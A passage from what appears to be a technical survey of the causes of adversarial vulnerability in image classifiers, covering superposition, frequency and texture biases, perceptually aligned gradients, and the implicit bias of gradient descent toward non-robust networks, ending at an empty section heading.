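Suppose a layer with 20 units represents 100 features whose directions have length 1 and are spread out as evenly as possible. Any two then overlap by about 0.2, positively or negatively. If an image contains two other features at full strength, they add at most 0.4 to the reading for "ostrich", and the network can learn to subtract that much. But an attacker can change each of the 99 other features by 0.05, raising those that overlap positively with "ostrich" and lowering those that overlap negatively. The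 reading then rises by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.99, as if an ostrich were fully present. If the attacker chose the directions of the changes at random, the reading would typically change by about 0.1.

Small changes add up here as they do in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, but some of the sensitivity now comes from overlap between features. That extra sensitivity is limited in this example. The 99 nudges have a combined ℓ2 length of 0.5, and a change of that length made directly to the ostrich feature would raise the reading by 0.5. The best mixture of the two, of the same length, would raise it √(100/20) ≈ 2.2 times as much. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that errors of this kind build up from layer to layer.

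### Experiments on small networks

Elhage and others suggested in 2022 that superposition might cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis tested this with a small network of the same design as theirs, which compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. The network represents more features when they are rarer in the training data, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how rare the features were. They allowed an attack to change the input by up to 10% of the average input length and measured its success by how much it increased the reconstruction error.

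They trained 30 such networks, with each feature present in 10% to 100% of inputs. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden unit, and for one type of attack the correlation was about 0.99. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora, 2026) reports that vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms. Vulnerability dipped temporarily where the network arranged features in opposite pairs.

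The reverse intervention also worked. Adversarially trained networks represented fewer features at the same rarity, and the average overlap between features was about half as large. These networks were often more robust than their number of features would predict, so the arrangement of features must also matter. The first intervention has a weakness, because changing the rarity of features also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, and the adversarially trained networks show the same trend without a change in rarity.

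Reconstruction involves no classes, but Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a classification task. Each input coordinate is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could check that a perturbation had not changed the correct answer. Adversarial examples existed when the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When it had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example failed.

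They also derived the best ℓ2 perturbation for turning class j into class k. It is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W maps inputs to the hidden layer and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions that the network uses to score the two classes. PGD attacks matched it with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match does little to show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because in a linear network the formula is the input gradient of the difference between the two scores, so PGD should follow it whether or not features overlap. Arora also notes that the formula does not establish superposition as the cause.

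When the features in the training data were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When pairs of features tended to occur together, 33% transferred. Stronger correlations, which linked all the classes in a ring, led the networks to nearly identical arrangements and raised transfer to 98%. Transfer thus depended on the networks sharing an arrangement, which correlations in the data can produce.

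### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody yet knows how to measure superposition directly in a network trained on photographs, because that would require a list of all its features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to estimate it indirectly. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The reconstruction should be worse if the layer contains more features or if its features overlap more.

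Gorton and Lewis compared four versions of ResNet18, a common image classifier, one trained normally and three trained against ℓ2 attacks of increasing size. The more robust networks had lower reconstruction error whether each reconstruction could use 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries. Gorton and Lewis could not think of an explanation other than reduced superposition, but Arora objects that nobody has tested the possible confounders. For example, robust networks may ignore fine detail, which would make their activations vary in fewer directions and be easier to reconstruct regardless of how the features overlap. The experiment also indicates only that adversarial training may reduce superposition, not that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust.

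Adversarial images also activated more dictionary entries than clean ones. In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351, while the single-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. Interference would increase the number of active entries, but so might any input unlike the autoencoder's training images, and Gorton and Lewis do not report a comparison with random noise.

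Stevinson and colleagues tested vision transformers, another type of image classifier. They narrowed the layer before the class scores and checked whether overlaps between the class directions predicted how an attack changes the scores of the other classes. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with a layer of 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 with 10, one for each class. The 2-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy on unattacked images to 58.7%.

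A similar pattern appeared without an artificial bottleneck. As stronger weight decay reduced the network's effective dimensions from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference between classes therefore shapes attacks on networks that use few dimensions. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers usually have hundreds of dimensions for ten classes and still have robust accuracies near zero, so crowding among the class directions is unlikely to be their main weakness. Features in earlier layers may well be more crowded, but Stevinson and colleagues examined those layers only in preliminary experiments. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

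### Does adversarial training discard fragile features?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposed that the two accounts are linked because adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. Elimadi used the same design of 100 features and 20 hidden units, but multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70, which stand for non-robust features, by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at each of four levels of rarity. Ordinary training dropped none at the two levels where features were rarest.

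The set-up makes this outcome almost unavoidable. The attacker's budget is 10% of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At the rarest setting, the budget is a little under 1, while a weak feature that is present has a value of about 0.19. The attacker has several times the budget needed to erase or fake any weak feature, and the network loses very little by ignoring it. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here refers only to how faint a feature is, not to how well it predicts a class. Elimadi also chose levels of rarity at which adversarial training drops more features than ordinary training. The study shows that the proposed link can work, but it is unknown whether it operates in image classifiers.

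An older paper, *Feature Purification* (2020), describes adversarial training differently. It proves that for certain tasks, ordinary training leaves non-robust features in a ReLU network's hidden weights, and adversarial training makes these features robust. If adversarial training mostly repairs features this way, the number of features does not have to fall.

### Where the two accounts disagree

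Either mechanism can cause vulnerability without the other. The two-coordinate classifier at the start of this section has no hidden layer, so it has no superposition. It is vulnerable because it uses a fragile pattern. In the classification task of Stevinson and colleagues, a network with enough dimensions has no adversarial examples, so the vulnerability of narrower networks comes from crowding features into too few dimensions. Researchers still dispute how much each mechanism contributes in networks trained on photographs.

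The accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on the data and how much the attacker can change the input. Stevinson and colleagues say the same feature can be robust in a network that represents it at right angles to whatever affects the decision, and fragile in one where the two overlap. Widening a network until nothing overlaps would make it robust if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, but would leave it vulnerable if the main cause is fragile patterns in the data.

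The shifted-label experiment is hard to explain by interference alone. If an attack raises the "frog" score by slightly changing features unrelated to frogs, a new network trained on the altered images should learn a false rule and fail on clean ones. In Goh's terms, the "frog" score would combine a robust feature with useless, fragile ones. Engstrom and colleagues had already argued that such mixtures cannot explain the result, because the attack would flip only the useless part and leave the robust part tied to the wrong label. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks encode interfering combinations of features that are themselves useful. This is plausible if related classes overlap more than unrelated ones, as "cat" and "dog" did in the vision transformers, but the explanation then relies on predictive patterns again.

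An artificial dataset with known patterns could separate the two explanations. Replacing every fragile pattern with an equally informative robust one would keep the number of features constant, so any gain in robustness would come from the patterns themselves. Keeping the fragile patterns and widening the network would test the effect of features sharing neurons. For photographs, the decisive experiment would be to reduce superposition without changing the data or using adversarial training, then measure robust accuracy, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for reducing superposition this way.

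## Image frequencies, textures and the gradients of robust networks

Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that networks learn fragile, predictive patterns, but not what these patterns look like. Two popular candidates are surface texture and fine detail that people overlook.

### High and low frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the spatial frequency of each wave is the number of cycles it completes across the picture. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, which is 32 pixels wide, the longest wave goes from light to dark and back once, and the shortest alternates from each pixel to the next, completing 16 cycles. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, so deleting them leaves only faint outlines. High frequencies carry sharp edges, fur and grain, so the photograph blurs without them.

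Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed that networks exploit high-frequency patterns that people barely perceive. They presented eight CIFAR-10 images that a network classified correctly from the high frequencies alone but incorrectly from the low frequencies alone, even though the low-frequency version looks almost identical to the original. If the network classifies the original correctly, the low-frequency version is an adversarial example whenever the allowed perturbation is at least as large as the distance between the two images.

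Eight selected images don't show how common this is. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on only one part of the spectrum and tested them on ordinary images, low frequencies gave accuracies of 62% to 77%, depending on the cut-off, and high frequencies never gave more than 20%. But this test understates how useful the high frequencies are, because the test images contained low frequencies that those networks had never seen. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues filtered the training and test images in the same way in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). On ImageNet, a network reached over 50% accuracy using high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible to people, so networks can learn from such detail, as the proposal requires.

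### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency noise?

Several groups proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it removes high frequencies from the input, but it failed. Yin and colleagues explain why. They added wave patterns of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 images and found that an ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who can't use high frequencies can still use many others.

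They also found that PGD perturbations for this network were spread roughly evenly across all frequencies. Such perturbations are "high-frequency" only compared with photographs, which are mostly low-frequency. Any perturbation with no bias toward particular frequencies would look high-frequency in this sense, because only a quarter of the wave patterns in a two-dimensional image have both their horizontal and vertical frequencies in the lower half of the range.

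Adversarial training shifted the perturbations towards low frequencies. It also raised accuracy on images with shot noise, a grainy distortion, from 68% to 83%, but lowered accuracy on foggy images, where the distortion is low-frequency, from 90% to 73%. Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother filters in their first layer, which makes them respond less to high frequencies. Smoothing an ordinary network's filters directly raised accuracy under PGD at a budget of about 8/255 only from 0.3% to 8.6%, compared with 40.3% for adversarial training, and lowered clean accuracy from 86% to 63%.

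The vulnerable frequencies also depend on the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, restricted PGD to chosen frequencies by deleting all others from the gradient at each step. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were most vulnerable to high frequencies, whereas ImageNet networks, even without adversarial training, were most vulnerable to low and middle ones. The frequencies useful for classification also differ between the datasets. Randomly deleting 90% of the lowest frequencies during training lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10 but about 35% on ImageNet.

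Maiya and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data alone because two architectures gave the same result, but both were convolutional networks with small filters. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) found in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that such filters matter. A filter three pixels wide cannot isolate a low-frequency wave, because the wave looks almost flat across three pixels. In general, narrower filters respond to a wider range of frequencies, so more of their response falls on high frequencies.

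To test this, they hid a faint signal in the training and test images. The signal was different for each class and was confined to low, middle or high frequencies. All their networks detected the low-frequency signal. The table gives the accuracy of four kinds of linear network, each with three hidden layers, when the signal was in the high frequencies.

| Network | Accuracy with a high-frequency signal |
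|---|---|
| Convolutional, small filters | 98.5% |
| Convolutional, filters as wide as the image | 41.0% |
| Small filters, different at each position | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 41.2% |

Such networks reach about 40% without a hidden signal, so the second and fourth hardly used the signal. The bias appears only when filters are both small and shared across positions. On MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency information, the architectures did not differ in this way.

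Attacks on vision transformers, which have almost no convolutions, produced lower-frequency perturbations than attacks on a ResNet18, but still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) and *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also conclude that both the data and the model determine the sensitive frequencies. Describing adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise is therefore fair for ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but it is not true in general and does not explain why networks are vulnerable.

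People use a narrower range of frequencies than networks do. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) added noise in one frequency band at a time and measured how much it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. The 14 human participants relied on a band one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The bands of 76 networks were two to four times as wide, so noise that people can ignore disrupts the networks. But adversarial training widened the band further while making networks more robust, so the extra width is unlikely to explain adversarial examples.

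### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested what networks look at by making images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture)).

If a network answers "cat" 100 times, "elephant" 300 times and something else 600 times, its shape bias is 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, and a standard ResNet-50 had 22.1%.

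The likely reason is that small patches are nearly enough to classify ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels still had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of the images. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training images in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, a network with the same limit reached only 10%. A full ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. It also performed better under noise and most other distortions, but its accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs was 60%, compared with 76% after ordinary training.

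That improvement was in robustness to random distortions, which does not necessarily bring robustness to attacks. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. Robustness to PGD attacks did not correlate with most other measures of performance, and neither shape bias nor any of the frequency biases explained performance across all the tests. Adversarially trained networks often showed different trends from the rest. Earlier studies had found that adversarial training increases shape bias. The bias may therefore be a side effect of robust training, and there is little evidence that increasing it by other means protects against attacks.

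The texture bias itself is now in dispute. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out three problems with the cue-conflict test:

- The "texture" cue also contains colours and pieces of outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows further examples.
- It covers the background as well as the object, so there is more of it.
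- The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

They removed one kind of information at a time instead. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts its global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape too. Smoothing an image with a filter that preserves edges suppresses its texture. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept on the altered images.

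| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this measure, the older network depends mainly on local shape, and better training reduces that dependence even with the same architecture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. Shuffling tiles creates artificial edges, and modern training includes image alterations that resemble some of the tests.

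The disagreement is partly about what counts as a texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture full of bottles as one, although each bottle has a shape. Both studies found that older networks rely on small local patterns more than people do, but neither shows that this reliance causes adversarial examples.

### What robust networks see

The gradients of robust networks show more directly what these networks respond to. Tsipras and others observed in 2018 that the input gradient of an adversarially trained network resembles the object in the picture, and that large image perturbations designed to fool such a network look like real features of the target class. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

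Robust networks also have different internal representations from ordinary ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and others (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, altered an unrelated image or random noise until its activations nearly matched those of a chosen image, as Ilyas and colleagues did to build their "robustified" training set. The result looked like the chosen image when the network was robust, but still looked like the starting point when the network was ordinary. Very different pictures can therefore have almost the same representation in an ordinary network.

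Santurkar, Tsipras and others (2019) generated images by starting from a blurry random picture and following a robust classifier's gradient towards a class. They used the same method to fill in missing parts of photographs and sharpen low-resolution ones. Salman, Ilyas and others (2020) found that robust ImageNet networks were often better starting points than ordinary networks for learning new image tasks, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

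### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Etmann, Lunz and others (2019) connected alignment with margin. For a linear classifier with the score w·x and a threshold of zero, the distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. For images of the same length, a larger margin therefore means a gradient that looks more like the image. If a CIFAR-10 image has length 30, a margin of 0.3 requires a cosine of 0.01, which is below the 0.018 typical of a random direction. A margin of 3 requires 0.1, more than five times the random value.

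The identity holds only if the threshold is zero. Otherwise, the distance is |w·x + b|/‖w‖ with a nonzero constant b, and a classifier can have a wide margin even if its weight vector w doesn't resemble the image. Etmann and colleagues found that the relationship also weakens in neural networks because they are non-linear.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed that a network's gradients look meaningful when it is much more robust off the data manifold than along it. The gradient has one part along the manifold, where images change in meaningful ways, and another perpendicular to it, which looks like noise. Suppose these parts have lengths 1 and 5. The noisy part then makes up 25/26, or 96%, of the gradient's squared length. If training shortens the noisy part to 0.2, its share falls to 4% and the meaningful part becomes visible. The account also predicts that too much robustness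 does harm, because the network eventually stops responding to meaningful changes as well.

This fits the off-manifold experiments described earlier, and it applies to any training method that shrinks the perpendicular part, not only adversarial training. Yin and colleagues had suggested a simpler reason, that robust gradients contain more low frequencies. Low frequencies could make a gradient smoother, but they wouldn't by themselves make it resemble an object such as a dog.

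In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explained why most of an adversarially trained network's saliency map is nearly blank. A saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. An ℓ∞ attack of small size ε changes the output f by about ε‖∇f‖₁, so training against it acts like a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute entries.

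Suppose a linear score has to rise by 1 between two classes that differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 0.5 in the second. The shortest weight vector that does this is (0.8, 0.4), which lets an ℓ∞ attacker change the score by up to 1.2ε. The sparse vector (1, 0) limits the change to ε. Against an ℓ2 attacker, (0.8, 0.4) is more robust, because the largest change in score is proportional to the vector's Euclidean length, which is 0.89 for (0.8, 0.4) and 1 for (1, 0).

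Lunk and colleagues proved a general version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the data and the network grow while the budget and weight decay shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible. Among such classifiers, it minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · (complexity of f),

where α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget, and the complexity is essentially the smallest weight penalty with which a very wide network can represent f. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training, which matches the original only for certain losses. In experiments with deeper networks, gradients became sparser as the ℓ∞ budget grew. Training against ℓ2 attacks did not make them sparser by the one measure, called Hoyer sparsity, for which Lunk and colleagues report this comparison.

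Sparsity cannot fully explain why robust networks have meaningful gradients. Training against ℓ2 attacks does not make gradients sparse, yet Santurkar and colleagues generated recognisable images with classifiers trained this way. The off-manifold account can explain meaningful gradients whether or not they are sparse, but it is harder to test because nobody knows the exact manifold of photographs.

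### Does training for aligned gradients produce robustness?

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks to have perceptually aligned gradients, rather than training them to be robust, and then measured their robustness. They added a term to the ordinary loss that rewards a high cosine similarity between the network's gradient for each class and a target direction. The targets came from images of that class or from a diffusion model. These networks were considerably more robust than ordinary ones, although they had seen no adversarial examples in training. Adding the term to adversarial training also increased robustness.

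The reason may be the link between a gradient's angle and its size, described in the section on linearity. Raising the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining two images from 0.05 to 0.5 lets the network separate them with a gradient one tenth as long. The experiment does not show that the effect comes from gradients looking meaningful to people, since the targets also point towards real images of other classes.

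### Small perturbations and human observers

People also respond to adversarial perturbations, though much more weakly than networks do. Elsayed, Shankar and others (2018) briefly showed people images with perturbations designed to fool several networks at once, with a size limit several times the usual 8 intensity steps. Participants had to choose between two classes, and when the image belonged to neither, they tended to pick the one the perturbation targeted. As a control, the researchers turned perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept their size the same but reduced their effect on people's accuracy.

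Perturbations can also influence people who have unlimited time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and others (2023) showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph, one perturbed towards "cat", for example, and the other towards another class. When asked which looked more like a cat, participants chose the first copy somewhat more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps. This was a slight preference in a forced choice, and participants did not mistake the picture for a cat. By contrast, a change of 2 steps often makes an ordinary network confidently wrong.

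Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much stronger effects with robust networks. They used perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 30 on images with 150,528 values, an average change of up to about 20 intensity steps per value. Perturbations of this size from adversarially trained networks often changed which object people reported, and could steer their answers towards a chosen category, while those from ordinary networks had little effect. Researchers cannot safely assume that attacks this large preserve the true label. This matters for whether human accuracy is a ceiling for robust networks, which the section on accuracy discusses.

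## How gradient training selects non-robust solutions

Adversarially trained networks often have the same architecture as ordinary ones, so more robust weight settings exist that ordinary training does not find. A large network can fit its training data with many different weight settings, and gradient descent favours some of them even when the loss does not. Researchers call this preference implicit bias and have mostly studied it as a reason networks do well on new data. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified kind of network, gradient descent generalises well, while drawing random weights until they fit the data does no better than chance once the network is wide enough. Since 2022, several groups have shown that the same bias can also lead to non-robust networks.

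### Margins in parameter space

Most of this work builds on a theorem by Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020). The theorem covers homogeneous networks, such as two-layer ReLU networks. In these networks, multiplying all the parameters θ by a positive number multiplies the output Φ(θ; x) by a fixed power of that number. The predicted label is the sign of the output, so this rescaling never changes it, and only the direction of θ matters.

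Suppose gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, brings the logistic or exponential loss low enough that every training example must be classified correctly. The loss then goes to zero, the parameters grow without limit, and their direction converges to a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1. Reaching an output of 1 with the smallest possible parameters amounts to getting the largest output margin from parameters of a fixed size. At a stationary point, no small change to the parameters gives a first-order improvement, but a better solution may exist elsewhere.

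For a linear classifier, a large margin in this sense also means a large distance to the boundary in input space. For networks the two can come apart, as an example from *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* illustrates. There are d training inputs, each with the value √d in its own coordinate and 0 in all others. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks with one hidden unit per coordinate fit them, each adding up the units of the positive examples and subtracting those of the negative ones:

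- In the robust network, unit i computes max(0, 2xᵢ/√d − 1).
- In the fragile network, unit i computes max(0, xᵢ/√d).

Both networks output exactly 1 or −1 on every training input. In the robust network, each unit outputs zero until its coordinate reaches half of √d, so for d = 3,072 no change shorter than 27.7 can flip a label. In the fragile network, every unit responds to any positive value. An attacker can therefore move a positive example's output from 1 to −1 by adding 0.072 to each of the 1,536 coordinates that belong to negative examples, a change of length 2.83.

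The fragile network nevertheless has the larger margin in parameter space. The thresholds that protect the robust network are also parameters, and they make its sum of squared parameters about twice that of the fragile network. Rescaling each network's two layers against each other to minimize this sum, which leaves the outputs unchanged, raises the ratio to about 55.

### Training points at nearly right angles

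Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, who constructed this example, proved that the same problem arises for every dataset of a certain kind. The m training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each label applies to at least a fixed fraction of them. A two-layer ReLU network with at least m hidden units can classify these inputs correctly and withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d. But in every two-layer ReLU network that is a stationary point of the margin problem, a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/m) flips the predicted label of every training input. If m is proportional to d and the inputs are close enough to perpendicular, this length does not grow with the dimension.

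The perturbation points along the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. At a stationary point, the weights of each hidden unit are themselves a combination of training inputs:

wⱼ = vⱼ · (sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ over the examples that activate unit j),

where vⱼ is the unit's output weight and no λᵢ is negative. Because the inputs barely overlap, subtracting the labelled sum from a positive example lowers the input to every unit with a positive output weight and raises the input to every unit with a negative one. The proof shows that a short step is enough to increase the negative units' combined contribution by 2, which takes the output from 1 to −1 or below.

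This attack stays within the space that the training data span, unlike the off-manifold attacks of Melamed and colleagues, which exploit what remains of the random initial weights after training. Shrinking the initial weights therefore does not prevent it.

The theorem is seriously restricted because it covers only training inputs and requires fewer inputs than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues tested whether the result holds without the second restriction by training on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels, for d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the points ended up within 10% of the smallest margin, and a perturbation along a single direction, with length well below √d, flipped the classification of all of these points. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

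### Clustered data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs and larger training sets. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d. All members of a cluster share a label, and each label has at least a fixed share of the clusters. With at least k·(ln d)² training examples, which is about 64 per cluster for d = 3,072, every network at a stationary point of the margin problem classifies new inputs correctly with high probability. Yet a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k) changes the classification of nearly all of these inputs. Another two-layer ReLU network would withstand perturbations of length √d/8 on the same data.

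Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 per class, whose centres are perpendicular and rescaled to length 1, and a network with only two hidden units. The first unit adds up the input's components along the 50 positive centres, and the second does the same for the negative centres. Each unit replaces a negative sum with zero. The network then subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, so at a positive centre it outputs 1 − 0 = 1.

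An attacker lowers the input's component along each positive centre by 0.01 and raises it along each negative centre by 0.01. The first sum falls to 0.5 and the second rises to 0.5, which puts the input on the boundary. The perturbation has a length of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. A classifier that picks the nearest centre would withstand a perturbation of almost 0.71 in length, half the distance between two centres. In general, for k centres, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1/√k, because the network sums over all the cluster directions and the small changes along them add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels.

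The attack direction depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so the same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on nearly every input and on every network that training might converge to. This reproduces both universal perturbations and transfer between networks, which few other theories derive from the training algorithm.

The theorem needs very high dimensions, however. For d = 3,072, its conditions allow at most 9 clusters, even if the centres are exactly perpendicular and each cluster is tight, with noise of 1/√d per coordinate. If the noise is instead 1 per coordinate, the conditions fail for any number of clusters.

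### Feature averaging and finer labels

These theorems describe the network after infinite training time. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024, *Feature Averaging*) instead analysed gradient descent step by step, for exactly perpendicular clusters, small initial weights and fixed output weights. They proved that after a finite number of steps, the weights of every positive hidden unit point almost exactly along the average of the positive centres, and those of every negative unit along the average of the negative centres. The trained network is therefore essentially the two-unit network in the example above, however many units it has.

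Li and colleagues then asked whether more detailed labels would help. When the network is trained to predict the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent aligns each unit with a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d, the best possible order. The finer labels do not guarantee this robustness, because Li and colleagues also constructed a network that predicts every cluster correctly, with almost no loss, but can be fooled by perturbations of order √(d/k). The implicit bias of gradient descent helps here because it leads to the robust solution.

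The proof requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For 10 clusters, that is ten billion dimensions, up to an unspecified constant, but experiments with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions showed the same behaviour. Li and colleagues also divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one ResNet18 on the two group labels and another on all ten class labels. When both networks were tested on identifying the group, the one trained on ten labels was more robust to ℓ2 attacks. Finer labels are at most a partial remedy, though, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was also trained on ten labels and has a robust accuracy of zero.

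### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah and others, 2020) describes a case where the network uses too few directions, rather than combining too many as in the cluster example. Shah and others built artificial data with linear and slab coordinates. A linear coordinate separates the classes with one threshold. In a slab coordinate, the classes occupy alternating intervals, so a classifier needs several thresholds. In one dataset, the first coordinate equals the label, and the second is 0 for class −1 and either 1 or −1 for class +1. Either of these coordinates is enough for perfect accuracy, and the rest are noise.

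Networks trained on such data learn only the simplest feature and ignore the others, even when these would make the classifier more robust. With one slab coordinate, ignoring it reduces robustness only slightly. Without noise, points of opposite classes are √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 apart, so the best boundary would be 1.12 from each, compared with 1 for a boundary that uses only the linear coordinate. With 96 independent slab coordinates, the classes would be 10 apart and the best boundary could withstand changes of up to 5, while a network that used only the linear coordinate would still fail at 1.

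Early demonstrations of simplicity bias used artificial or partly artificial datasets because "simple feature" had no general definition. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gave a rigorous definition and established the effect for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity bias and feature averaging both leave the network with a nearly flat boundary where a bent one would stay further from the data, although the two look like opposites.

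### A different activation function

The negative results depend on the ReLU as well as on gradient descent. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced each hidden unit with a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, which computes

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For p = 1, this activation is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it is the ordinary ReLU multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the weights and the input, so when p > 1 a unit responds weakly to inputs that are poorly aligned with its weights.

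This matters most early in training. If the initial weights are small, they first change direction while staying small. Each positive unit turns towards the positive clusters that activate it, and each cluster's pull is proportional to cos^(p−1), where cos is the cosine between the unit and the cluster's centre. Suppose a unit's cosine is 0.6 with one centre and 0.3 with another. With an ordinary ReLU (p = 1), both centres pull equally, and the unit moves towards their average. With p = 3, the closer centre pulls four times as hard (0.36 against 0.09), and the unit ends up specialising in it.

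With centres of length 1, a classifier whose units point along the class averages fails at a perturbation length of about 1/√k, while a pReLU classifier with one unit per centre withstands almost √2/2 ≈ 0.71. In 2024, Min and Vidal proved this only for classifiers they wrote down by hand, and conjectured that training would find them. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), they proved the half of the conjecture about the robust classifier. (A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, is a collection of clusters with Gaussian noise.) They first showed that under perturbations of length √2/2, every classifier misclassifies at least the smaller class's share of the data. They then proved that training a pReLU network with p > 2 by gradient flow, without adversarial examples, brings it close to this limit when the clusters are tight.

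The proof assumes a squared loss, small initial weights, and, for each cluster, at least one unit that starts clearly closer to that cluster than to the others. Random initial weights do not meet the last condition in high dimensions, although training from them still found the robust classifier in experiments. Small initial weights are essential because large ones leave the network with the off-manifold weakness that Melamed and colleagues described.

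### Slow convergence to a robust limit

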